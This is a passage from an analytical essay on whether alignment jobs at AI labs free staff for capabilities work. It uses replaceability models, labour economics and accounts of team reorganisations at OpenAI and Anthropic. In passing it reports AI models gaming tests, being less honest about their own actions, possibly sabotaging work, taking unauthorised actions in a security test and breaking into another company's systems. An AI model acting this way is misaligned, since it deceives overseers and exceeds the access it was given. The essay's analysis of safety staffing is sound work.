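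OpenAI also has reasons to care about faults in unreleased models, because its own staff use them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company was trying out internally. The model failed in ways that the pre-release tests had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The more research AI companies hand over to their own models, the more they will lose when those models mislead them, which should lead them to pay for some alignment work long before any customer is involved. However, internal use will not reveal faults that staff have no way of seeing.

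### When the law requires the work

Laws can make a company pay for work that customers don't reward. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The risks it covers include loss of control, which few customers would ask about. If a law requires a company to assess that risk, somebody at the company will do it whether or not a safety-motivated researcher applies for the job, so the first premise is true of that assessment.

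A company may do a legally required assessment poorly. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the California law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said that a passage in its safety report was there to clarify ambiguous wording in its safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the relevant state department would not confirm or deny any investigation. An inspector can check whether a company ran a test and wrote up the result, but it is much harder to check whether the test would have caught a model that was hiding something. A company can comply with the law without finding out. A researcher who cares about the answer might do the same assessment better.

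### Safety scores that rise with capability

*What just happened?*, a critical history of the alignment field, argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted the idea of alignment research towards boosting capabilities. If that is right, the companies would have other reasons to want much of the work now called alignment.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gave each of many models a general capability score, based on tests of things like knowledge and reasoning, and compared it with the model's scores on various safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. For many of the safety benchmarks, the two were highly correlated. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and present the better safety score as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

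If ten models rank in nearly the same order on general capability and on a test of truthfulness, the next, more capable model will probably do better on truthfulness too, even if nobody works on truthfulness. A researcher who takes credit for the improvement has to show that it was larger than the extra capability alone would have produced. The first premise looks strong for this kind of benchmark, since the company gets the higher score from work it was going to do anyway.

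But a high correlation doesn't show that the company would have done a particular piece of alignment work without her. The most capable models tend to come from the richest companies, which also employ the most alignment staff, so the work of those staff may explain part of the rise in safety scores. Comparing finished models can't separate their contribution from the effect of capability. That would require training the same model with and without the alignment work. A high correlation also doesn't make the property unimportant. A model that knows more will give fewer false answers, which is valuable whether the improvement comes from alignment work or from capability.

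A low correlation also doesn't prove that companies would neglect the work. Greater capability alone does not make a model refuse to help with fraud, and it may make the help more useful. Companies still pay for work on refusals because they want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. To identify work that a company would leave undone, we have to ask whether greater capability would bring the improvement by itself, and whether anyone who could hurt the company would notice if the improvement were missing. A benchmark can help answer the first question but not the second.

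The study covered models from 2024, and the relationship it found may not hold for agents that work for hours without supervision. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than earlier models but less honest about its own actions than its immediate predecessor.

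## Who would do the work instead?

Suppose a company offers a safety-motivated researcher a job building a monitor that catches its coding model gaming tests, and she turns it down. The company's response determines three quantities in the earlier model: the chance that it gets the work done without her (*p*), the safety value of the replacement's work (*a′*), and the share of freed capacity that goes to capabilities (*r*). The company might hire another safety-motivated applicant or an outside engineer without that motive, move a colleague over from capabilities work, give the task to AI agents, or leave it undone.

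### Five possible replacements

On a well-known alignment team, the next candidate may well be someone who applied for the same reason she did. In that case *p* is close to 1 and *a′* is close to *a*. The company fills the job either way, so by accepting it she frees none of its staff. She does free the other applicant, and what he does instead should count too. If he joins a safety non-profit, *r* is close to zero, and she has indirectly added safety work that the formula leaves out. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), an article by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers, gives this indirect effect as one reason not to dismiss one's own impact. But if he can't find another alignment job and joins a capabilities team, *r* goes up.

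An outside engineer without the motive may do the job worse, which would lower *a′*, though people dispute how much worse. Without the job, he might work for a bank or a robotics firm. He might also join a rival's capabilities team, since that work requires the same skills, so *r* is not zero here either.

Capabilities work directly loses a researcher only when the replacement is a colleague moved from that work. In that case, *r* can be close to 1. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising models whose work people can't easily check, wrote in a comment on *What just happened?* that applied alignment work "often funges with capabilities work". He meant that companies can staff it by reassigning researchers who are not mainly motivated by safety.

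Even then, *r* depends on whether the company can replace the colleague in his current job. Suppose he adds 5 units to capabilities there and a new hire would add 4. Moving him to the alignment job would reduce capabilities by 1 unit. The safety-motivated researcher prevents that loss by taking the alignment job, so *r* is 1/5, or 0.2. If the company couldn't replace him, *r* would be 1.

AI agents use computing power and take some time from whoever checks their work. They are good replacements when a computer can check the result, such as when the company needs a thousand new coding tasks with tests that are hard to cheat. They are worse at investigating an incident and writing a report that gives an accurate sense of what happened, which is Marks's example of a task nobody can reliably score. An agent might also sabotage the work, in which case *a′* could be negative. Richard Ngo, who wrote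 *What just happened?* after working at DeepMind and OpenAI, suspects that Anthropic already relies on AI help so heavily that it can't track whether its current models deceive it.

In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues for trying extremely hard to use AI labour to improve civilisation's capacity to handle the alignment problem. If this succeeds, *p* will rise for many kinds of alignment work, including some that companies now leave undone. It should rise last for work that people don't trust an AI to do, such as checking whether AI agents are honest.

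The remaining possibility is that nobody does the work. The company may find no one else suitable at the salary it offers, or may drop the project. In either case *p* is zero.

Often, though, the company would eventually assign someone to the work, after the fault caused a public failure. Raemon, a commenter on Ngo's post, argued that solving such a problem early gains little because the solution helps the company move faster. Dangerous systems then arrive sooner, so the world has no more time after the solution than it would have had anyway, and it has less time overall to work on problems that are harder to see. Another commenter replied that this argument requires a failure so plain that the whole world would pause until someone solved the problem, while a company will start work on much weaker evidence. But that commenter accepted that easily visible problems will eventually attract some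 effort, which makes any one person's contribution smaller than it looks.

The table below applies the formula to each replacement, using invented values for *a′* and *r*. As before, *a* = 10, *k* = *k′* = 2 and *c* = 5. Each row assumes the company is certain to choose that replacement.

| Who does the work if she declines? | *p* | *a′* | *r* | Safety gain | Capabilities gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
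| Another safety-motivated applicant | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| An outside hire without the motive | 1 | 6 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| A colleague from capabilities, whose post stays empty | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| AI agents | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Nobody | 0 | none | none | 10 | 2 |

She won't know which row applies. Suppose she puts the chance of another safety-motivated applicant at 30 per cent, of AI agents at 10 per cent, and of each of the other three at 20 per cent. Her expected safety gain is then 4.2 and her expected capabilities gain is 2.0. Nearly half the safety gain comes from the 20 per cent chance that nobody would do the work, and half the capabilities gain comes from the 20 per cent chance that the company would move a colleague. So before accepting, she should ask the hiring manager what the team did the last time it failed to fill a post.

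### How much worse would the replacement be?

Some people who object to treating researchers as replaceable say that few people advance the frontier of AI, and that the best candidate for such a role is often far better than the second best. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about hiring in general. Organisations often say hiring is very hard, which suggests their first choice is a much better fit than their next one.

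If researchers differ this much, *a* − *a′* is large and taking the job does a lot of good. But the same differences would make one of the company's best capabilities researchers hard to replace if it moved him into alignment, so letting him stay in capabilities does more harm too.

However, much production alignment work doesn't need a rare researcher. Marks described a lot of recent unpublished work as "boring", meaning that the team applied an obvious technique and dealt with mundane problems specific to Anthropic's training system. Marks also gave the example of making training tasks harder for models to cheat on. A good machine-learning engineer who already knows the company's system might do this work better than a newly hired alignment researcher, at least for the first few months. In that case *a′* is higher than *a*, and the researcher makes the product slightly less safe by taking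 the job.

The gap is probably larger when part of the job is deciding what to look for. An engineer can run a sycophancy test as well as anyone once it exists, but someone has to think of the test before a sycophantic model is released.

Motive might also affect whether someone checks that a better score reflects a real fix. Suppose a detector finds that a coding model games 8 per cent of its tasks, and a manager wants the figure below 1 per cent. An engineer can achieve that by training the model against the detector, but some of the gaming may only have changed into forms the detector misses. To find out how much, he would have to build a second detector, keep it out of the training, and read a few hundred of the model's attempts himself. That might take three weeks, and it can only make his result look worse. People who want safety-motivated researchers in these jobs expect them to do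 this check and expect others to skip it.

Safety-motivated researchers may not differ that much from the engineers who would replace them. Keeping some test data out of training is standard practice in machine learning, and plenty of engineers who never think about extinction dislike fixes that pass a test without solving the problem. They also know that a customer may discover such a fix later. A safety-motivated researcher has the same manager and launch date as these engineers, and may also worry that her team will lose its influence if she causes a delay.

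Ngo thinks alignment researchers consider their effect on the world more seriously than any other community of comparable size, while nearly all capabilities researchers mainly follow incentives. But much of *What just happened?* describes safety-motivated people who found good-sounding reasons to help build the technology they feared. Ngo distinguishes altruism from integrity, and thinks willingness to criticise powerful people is much better evidence of integrity than donations or personal sacrifices. If he is right, the best person to build the second detector is whoever will report a bad result to a manager who doesn't want one, and that person could be the replacement.

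No published study seems to compare the alignment work of people who have this motive with that of people who don't. Researchers could give two equally skilled groups of engineers, one with the motive and one without, the same faulty model and deadline, then have an independent team count the faults left in each repaired version. Until somebody does this, any figure for how much motive adds to *a* is a guess, often made by people who have the motive themselves.

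Motive has a clearer effect on what she does with the experience afterwards. Marks thinks many safety researchers should work on production systems for a while, so that they don't overlook simple improvements and so that companies can adopt later safety methods quickly and correctly. They also learn things about how models generalise that can inform longer-term research. Marks suggests staff who can do both kinds of work should alternate between them. An engineer on loan from capabilities would learn the same things about the training system, but he would use them in capabilities work when he returned.

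### Why one more applicant adds less than one job

Replaceability came into this debate largely from career advice. 80,000 Hours made it one of its key ideas when it started in 2012, and illustrated it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had not taken the job, someone else would probably have performed many of them, so taking the job saves fewer than 100 additional lives.

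In its early days the organisation sometimes went further, suggesting that a person's direct impact is typically near zero and using this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. In 2015 it apologised for presenting too simple a view, and worried that it had put people off joining valuable organisations, including itself. The surgeon example shows that a person's true effect is smaller than the visible one, but not how much smaller, so the remaining benefit or harm could still be large.

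Economics can help estimate how much smaller. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* examines how many extra jobs exist in a field, on average, for each additional person looking for work there. Suppose 1,000 more people with the right skills start looking for alignment jobs, and competition for posts pushes pay down a little. Suppose also that for each 1 per cent fall in pay, companies create 300 more jobs and 200 people already in the field leave for other work. A 2 per cent fall then creates 600 new jobs and 400 vacancies, enough for all the newcomers. The field gains 600 workers, or 0.6 for each newcomer.

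The general formula uses two elasticities. The elasticity of demand (*e*<sub>d</sub>) measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to pay, and the elasticity of supply (*e*<sub>s</sub>) measures how strongly workers' willingness to do the job responds to pay:

Extra jobs per newcomer = *e*<sub>d</sub> / (*e*<sub>s</sub> + *e*<sub>d</sub>)

In the example, the elasticities are in the ratio 3 to 2, so each newcomer adds 3/5 of a job. If the elasticities are equal, each newcomer adds half a job. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* uses the same fraction to divide the gain from an extra applicant between applicants and firms.

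If 1,000 newcomers add 600 jobs between them, each adds 0.6 of a job on average. Any one newcomer adds either a whole job or none, because a company may not react to several extra applications and then open a new post after one more. A person who can't tell whether her application will be the decisive one should use the average.

The number of jobs a newcomer adds differs a great deal between fields. If a regulator caps the number of places, as with medical training in the United Kingdom, a newcomer adds close to zero. When workers can easily move to another industry, as they can from banking or consultancy, many leave as pay falls, and a newcomer adds less than half a job. Charity workers often want that particular kind of work and stay when pay falls, so a newcomer there probably adds between half a job and one. An employer who hires everyone who clears a fixed bar, a practice called threshold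 hiring, will take on almost one more person for each good applicant.

Alignment hiring has features of all of these. Safety-motivated researchers resemble the charity workers, while machine-learning engineers can earn as much elsewhere. If a team's headcount is capped for the year, an extra applicant changes who gets the posts but not how many there are. A team that hires anyone who meets its standard may grow by one with each such applicant. The same company might hire the first way this year and the second way next year.

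There is no published estimate of the elasticity of labour supply for alignment researchers, and estimates for much larger occupations disagree. One study of nurses put the elasticity of supply to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, while a later one put it at about 0.1. *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2025) models a labour market in which the elasticity differs between occupations. That is more realistic than using one figure for everybody, but a job applicant would still have to guess the figure for her own field. Kuhn doubts that anyone can work out the counterfactual cleanly, since applicants don't know what others earn and firms are bad at judging applicants.

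The calculation still helps with the fungibility argument, because it also applies to the people whom newcomers displace. If 1,000 newcomers add 600 alignment jobs, 400 people leave alignment. Even if all 400 look for capabilities jobs, where each extra applicant adds half a job, capabilities employment rises by only 200. For each safety-motivated person who joins the field, alignment therefore gains 0.6 of a worker and capabilities gains 0.2. On these figures, the net effect is harmful only if a capabilities worker does more than three times as much harm as an alignment worker does good.

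This treats all workers as equally skilled, so it leaves out any difference between *a* and *a′*. It also leaves out the colleague the company would have moved internally, because he never enters the outside market.

### When each person expects another to do it

So far the researcher has taken other people's choices as given. That can mislead her if they are reasoning about her in the same way.

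Anna and Ben work at different AI companies. Each could develop an alignment method that would also make models much easier to sell. Once either company has the method, the other will copy it, so faster capabilities would cause 6 units of harm in total, whether one or both of them develop it. Each would also add 1 unit of safety by doing the work carefully. In this example, a unit of safety cancels a unit of harm, and nobody else would develop the method.

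| | Ben holds back | Ben goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna holds back** | 0 | −5 |
| **Anna goes ahead** | −5 | −4 |

If Anna expects Ben to go ahead, the harm will happen whatever she does, and joining in improves the result from −5 to −4, so she counts her effect as +1. Ben reasons the same way. Together they think they have done 2 units of good, but the world is 4 units worse off than if both had held back.

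Each correctly calculates the effect of changing their own decision while the other's stays fixed. If each expected the other to hold back, both would see that going ahead changes the result from 0 to −5, and neither would do so. So the outcome depends on what they expect of each other, and a promise they both trusted would be enough to avoid the harm.

The same reasoning can stop people from doing good work. Suppose Anna and Ben could each find a hidden fault in a model, and finding it is worth 10 units. Anna expects Ben to find it, so she counts her own effect as zero and takes a job elsewhere. If Ben does the same, neither finds the fault and they lose all 10 units.

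A careful person can sometimes avoid the problem without any promise. If a company offers one harmful job first to Anna and then to Ben, and Ben knows he is the last candidate, he will see that the job stays unfilled if he refuses, and he will turn it down. Anna can predict this, so she should turn it down too. But job applicants rarely know their place in the queue, and if Ben wrongly believes there is a third candidate, he will accept.

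80,000 Hours gives a moral reason not to excuse harmful work on the grounds that someone else would do it. Most moral theories that don't judge acts only by their consequences forbid harming someone even if another person would do it anyway. For example, it is still wrong to shoot a man whom a hitman is about to shoot. Doing harmful work may also damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same.

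Applied alignment work seldom does harm as directly as that. Marks offered a closer comparison, to engineers who improve a weapon's targeting to spare civilians, knowing this will make their army more effective. Ngo agreed that the comparison fit.

### Choosing on behalf of many people

Ngo argued in August 2026 that people who want to improve the world should assume they are choosing for many more people than themselves. He says safety-motivated researchers at one AI company made the excuse that someone else would build a dangerous product if they didn't, but that "someone else" was mostly safety-motivated researchers at other companies making the same excuse. His main example is ChatGPT.

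Some of Ngo's reasons concern effects that an ordinary calculation could include. A respected researcher who joins a company makes it more acceptable for others to join, and some will copy her because they trust her judgement. If two others follow her, she should count three decisions instead of one. She also helps set the norms of her field. Ngo also thinks people who were right about one problem, such as the risk from AI, are more likely to be right about others, so their work may matter more than most.

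Ngo also gives reasons that don't depend on what her decision causes. Two people with similar training who consider the same argument will often reach the same conclusion without ever speaking, so when one of them decides, she learns something about what the other will do. Ngo sees this link as a reason to treat their decisions as one choice. He also appeals to the Kantian idea of acting on a rule that one could want everybody to follow. Finally, he thinks underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it, because a person who underestimates it is making choices that matter much more than she realises.

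Ngo thinks someone who followed the rule would be much less likely to join or stay at an unethical organisation to limit its harm. They would also prefer research that rewards deep investigation over research that looks useful only as a small addition to what others are doing. Ngo admits that the rule is blunt but would rather people applied it too often than too rarely.

Ngo compares arguments about marginal effects with attempts to time a stock market bubble. An adviser might agree that shares are absurdly overpriced and still offer to invest a client's money while prices rise and sell just before they fall. The client should be very sceptical, because the plan depends on what thousands of other investors do, and many of them have the same plan. Their buying also makes the bubble bigger. He thinks a researcher who plans to do good at the margin of a dangerous race is in a similar position.

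The comparison with investors fits best when someone joins an AI company intending to leave before its work becomes too dangerous. If every safety-motivated employee waits for the others to leave first, the company keeps them all. The comparison fits less well when someone fixes a particular fault this year and the benefit doesn't depend on leaving at the right time. Plans to leave in time are tempting and difficult to carry out, which is a reason to be suspicious of them. But some investors do sell in time, so the comparison doesn't show that a given plan is wrong.

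A commenter named Lukas gave the best defence of marginal reasoning in the discussion. Lukas agreed that counterfactuals are hard to judge and that people often rationalise, but saw no great alternative, and preferred a community where people honestly try to work out the effects of their actions to one that rules out whole categories of argument. Lukas thought rules strict enough to prevent all rationalisation would demand too much conformity and exclude too many plans that might work. Lukas also pointed out that many of the people Ngo criticises never denied speeding up AI, but thought the benefits outweighed the harm. To show that they were wrong by their own standards, Ngo would have to estimate both.

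Another commenter argued that people who fear they are rationalising should lean towards standard economics, because others can check the steps. If a researcher says that accepting an offer adds 0.6 of an alignment job, a colleague can ask where each elasticity came from. A claim about how many people she is choosing for is harder to check, because she might count everyone who shares her worries when that supports what she wants to do, and only herself when it doesn't.

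Ngo replied to Lukas that he wants the community to treat appeals to counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. People on either side of the dispute could accept his other proposal, which is to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on and say so when those beliefs turn out to be false. A researcher who joins a company could write down that she expects the company to move someone out of capabilities if she declines, and could ask her manager a year later whether that was true.

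The two ways of reasoning give different answers only when the likely replacement is someone whose choice is correlated with the applicant's. If that person is also motivated by safety, the applicant should ask who would do the work if everyone like them declined. If the company would give the work to AI agents or an indifferent engineer, the whole group declining would change little more than one applicant declining.

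In the earlier mixed example, she put the chance of a safety-motivated replacement at 30 per cent. If the whole group declines the job and the other four possibilities keep their relative chances, the safety gain from filling it rises from 4.2 to about 5.6, and the capabilities gain from 2.0 to about 2.6. Both rise by roughly a third, so the exchange rate at which the job stops doing net good stays at about 2.1. With these figures, choosing for the group makes the decision more important but doesn't change the answer. Ngo's rule counts against taking the job only if the work does net harm when the whole group does it, which would need a separate argument.

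The influence of safety-minded staff also depends on their numbers. *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, considers a political dispute inside an AI company that they could win if they made up half the workforce. At 5 per cent, they would lose however well they coordinated, and should put their effort into persuading new recruits. For when they are close to the number they need, the reply suggests a pledge that takes effect only once enough people have signed.

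Such a pledge would solve Anna and Ben's problem, since neither would have to hold back alone. It would be harder to organise among people who might apply for the same job, because they often don't know who the others are. They also get little reward for declining the job. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague decided in 2023 not to write up several ideas for making language models more capable, commented that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. Kulveit said the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since improved. Ngo answered that communities that do give such credit will achieve more of their goals in the long run, even if they stay smaller.

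## What the record shows about moving staff between alignment and capabilities

A safety-motivated researcher who does alignment work frees the most capacity for capabilities if the company would otherwise have moved someone from capabilities to do it. AI companies do sometimes move staff between alignment and capabilities. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and comes from employees' posts, company statements and news reports that often rely on anonymous sources. It usually shows which team people left, but much less often what they did next.

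### OpenAI's interpretability team after 2020

At the end of 2020, several OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic. One of them, Chris Olah, had led OpenAI's interpretability research. Several members of his old team stayed, but by August 2022 most of them no longer worked on interpretability, according to Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. Hilton did not say whether they moved to other alignment work, to capabilities or elsewhere.

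OpenAI's main group for other alignment research had seven members at the time of the split. Hilton could trace them because a published paper on summarising text listed all seven. By 2022, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic.

The interpretability case is some evidence against the first premise of the fungibility argument, that the company would get the work done anyway. After their leader left, most of the people still at OpenAI who knew how to do interpretability research stopped doing it. If customers had been asking for this work, the company would presumably have kept the researchers on it. OpenAI had published new interpretability research by 2024, so the work was delayed rather than lost.

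A few people moved towards alignment in the same period. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, began spending half his time on safety in 2022. Hilton also wrote that some capabilities researchers were looking for ways to help with alignment. He thought OpenAI's leaders controlled staffing and resources but largely let researchers choose their directions, and he expected the leaders to welcome talented people who wanted to start new alignment projects.

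### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, a longtime alignment researcher, led the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to the promised 20%. They said its computing power came through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but executives routinely turned the team down. One of the six said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

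The pledge was so vague that it was hard to say when OpenAI had broken it. Nobody told the team, for example, whether to expect 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The pledge was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was growing fast. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then. The pledge would be worth 20 units, or 5 a year. If OpenAI was using 400 units a year by the third year, those 5 units would be just over 1 per cent of that.

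OpenAI later told US senators that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, and that it was keeping it. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence and said many teams would contribute. But OpenAI made the promise while introducing the new team, which it described as its main bet in basic research, and people inside and outside the company thought the computing power was for that team. OpenAI's explanation also does not address the complaint that executives kept refusing the team's requests.

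Those refusals show that OpenAI's leaders ranked the team below other uses of the chips, but alignment researchers were not the only ones disappointed. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a February 2026 news report, describes similar complaints from researchers who did not work on large language models. Teams making image and video generators also felt neglected.

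Kahn's sources also said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to get it computing power. He lost that standing in November 2023, after he and other board members voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Five sources said the shortages got worse after that, though another said the team had faced them from the start. In the simple model of a profit-seeking company, hiring a safety-motivated person does not change how the company wants to divide its resources. If most of these sources are right, someone senior enough can change it, at least while the other leaders still listen to him. Few applicants for applied alignment jobs will have anything like a chief scientist's influence.

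### Where the Superalignment staff went

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

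Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that they planned to put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. That would move effort from long-range alignment to applied alignment, but it would not necessarily move any staff to capabilities.

Three months later Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, told Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI* that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. This was his own estimate, and it covers more than the Superalignment team. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where OpenAI let them work on similar projects.

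If the count is about right, some 14 people left the company in a few months. Neither Kahn nor Goldman identifies anyone from the Superalignment team who moved to capabilities work. Some probably did, since only some of the 25 people are known to have kept similar projects. But the best-documented loss to alignment research at OpenAI came from resignations, which do not add staff to the capabilities teams.

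### Did OpenAI move safety researchers against their will?

Soon after these departures, people argued online over whether 80,000 Hours should keep advertising OpenAI's safety jobs. One participant said that people hired to research catastrophic misalignment had basically not ended up in product or capabilities jobs against their will. The participant also considered OpenAI's recent papers on interpretability and on supervising very capable models to be obviously attempts at safety research.

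A critic replied that OpenAI didn't need to transfer anyone, and doubted that a manager would ever tell a dedicated safety researcher to work on capabilities. But it is often unclear whether a task is safety or capabilities work, and an employee has many reasons to agree with her boss in those cases. She ends up asking whether the task could ever help safety instead of how much it probably will. A junior engineer also can't refuse many tasks before she loses her job. While working at OpenAI, a friend of the critic concluded that the work was good for alignment. Within months of quitting, the friend was horrified by concerns they had earlier dismissed.

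One critic accepted that the jobs were aimed at catastrophic risk but thought most people who took them would still do more for capabilities than for safety. To avoid that, an employee would need political skill, resistance to social pressure and a detailed view of which research helps, none of which the company hires for. A defender of the jobs answered that it is fair to call researching and publishing safety methods a safety job, even if the company never uses the results.

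The first claim is about transfers and the critic's reply is about tasks, so both can be true. Suppose a company hires a researcher to study how models deceive their supervisors. In March her manager asks her to reduce false answers in the next release, and in June to speed up the code that trains the model on those corrections. She agrees to both requests. By June she is doing capabilities work, but the company's records show no transfer because she is still on the alignment team.

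The claim is also less reassuring because people who strongly object to a new assignment can resign, so those who stay will mostly be the ones who found it acceptable. A company could therefore lose a large part of its alignment research without forcing anyone into another job. Nobody in the argument said how many people had moved or how many of them had agreed to it, so the claim depends on the participant's knowledge of the people involved.

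### Reorganisations at OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI, where he advised executives and the board on how ready the company and the world were for very powerful AI. He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the former economics group of his team, AGI Readiness, would move to the new chief economist, and everyone else would join other teams. Some projects would go to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was then setting up.

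OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment too, about sixteen months later. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had transferred the team's seven employees and made Achiam its "chief futurist". According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a spokesperson could not say where the other team members had gone, but said they were doing similar work.

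Neither case is much evidence about alignment research. Brundage's team worked on policy and on how OpenAI released its models, and had started the programme in which outsiders try to make new models misbehave. Mission Alignment, despite its name, existed largely to explain the company's mission to employees and the public, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. It also checked that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with that mission. Counting it as a lost alignment team would overstate how many alignment researchers OpenAI has moved.

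In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes, and had given senior staff in separate teams responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI denied this and said it still had research leaders for each area, all reporting to Saachi Jain. Engadget corrected its own story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), adding that, as far as it understood, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

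Even if OpenAI had spread the work among other teams, that might not have weakened it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that a central team's warnings can be filed and ignored, because the people who write them are not the ones who work most closely with the models. But an assessor who reports to the person responsible for a launch may find it harder to recommend a delay. The organisation chart alone does not show which effect is larger.

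Meta and xAI do not seem to have published similar detail about where their safety staff go. xAI can't have had many moves to trace, since Olson counted only two or three safety staff there.

### Moves into safety work in 2026

The largest known staff moves in 2026 were towards safety. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. That was about 5 per cent of its staff, based on around 3,000 employees in May. Security work protects the company's systems and makes it harder for a model to get out of its test environment, but it does not change what the model tries to do. Product engineers are also not necessarily capabilities researchers. The case shows how many people a company can move when it wants to, but none of them are known to have moved between capabilities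 and alignment.

Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. By early September it had disclosed that it paused training on unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan describes new monitoring and tighter access to Anthropic's systems, but does not mention capabilities researchers being moved to alignment.

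After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment", according to its August report on the incident. Altman told Heath that the company had moved a significant amount of computing power and a significant number of researchers to alignment research and monitoring, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*. He said OpenAI did this not only because of the break-in but also because its most powerful models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and improving faster than expected.

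This is the best public evidence that a company will move capabilities staff to alignment work when it needs to, as Marks said often happens. If OpenAI had already employed twenty more alignment researchers that August, it might have redirected fewer people, and the extra researchers would have freed some staff to work on capabilities. Or it might have redirected just as many people and finished more of the work, because the pause was costing it money and it wanted to restart training safely.

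Moving staff in the summer of 2026 also took unusually little from capabilities work, because OpenAI had paused training and some of the people who would have worked on the halted runs probably had less to do. The company has not said how many researchers it redirected, which teams they came from, or how many went back once training restarted.

### From understanding models to monitoring them

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team began turning from a full explanation of neural networks towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*. A full explanation had proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working better, and Anthropic was already using them to build monitors for its production systems, although the team did not yet consider them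 reliable enough to be the main defence.

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. Its leader, Neel Nanda, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team would choose tasks that researchers can test on today's models as stand-ins for important safety problems. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model realised it was being tested. The company's Deep Alignment group has made a similar shift.

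None of these researchers is known to have moved to capabilities, and their reasons for changing direction were partly scientific. A monitor that catches a deceptive model next year may well be more valuable than a theory that nobody can finish. But the fungibility argument now applies more to their jobs. If the interpretability researchers had left, a company would probably not have paid an engineer to continue an unfinished theory of neural networks, but it is much more likely to assign one to a monitor that its products already depend on.

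A person who takes a long-range job because nobody else would do the work may therefore find, two years later, that she is doing work the company would hire someone else to do if she left. In the earlier model, *p*, the chance that the company would get the work done without her, has gone up even though she never changed employer or team. She may still be doing more good than before if the new work is valuable enough or she does it much better than her replacement would. She can't tell from her original reasons for taking the job, so she would have to work it out again for the new work.

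### What a dissolved team can prove

Dissolving an alignment team shows that a company can reassign the people it hired, but not that hiring any one of them had freed someone else to work on capabilities. A company might have 30 capabilities researchers and 10 alignment researchers, one of whom is motivated by safety. If it dissolves the alignment team after two years and moves all ten people to capabilities, it will have 40 capabilities researchers. The safety-motivated researcher's effect on that number depends on what the company would have done if she had declined the job.

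| If she had declined, the company would have... | Her effect while the team exists | Her effect after it ends |
|---|---|---|
| hired a capabilities researcher instead | −1 | 0 |
| moved a capabilities researcher to alignment | +1 | +1 |
| left the post empty | 0 | +1 |

In the first row, the company had money for 40 researchers and would otherwise have spent her salary on a 31st capabilities researcher. She kept the number of capabilities researchers at 30 for two years, the opposite of what should happen if the fungibility argument is right. The argument holds only in the second row, where capabilities would have had 29 researchers without her. The announcement looks the same to an outsider in all three cases.

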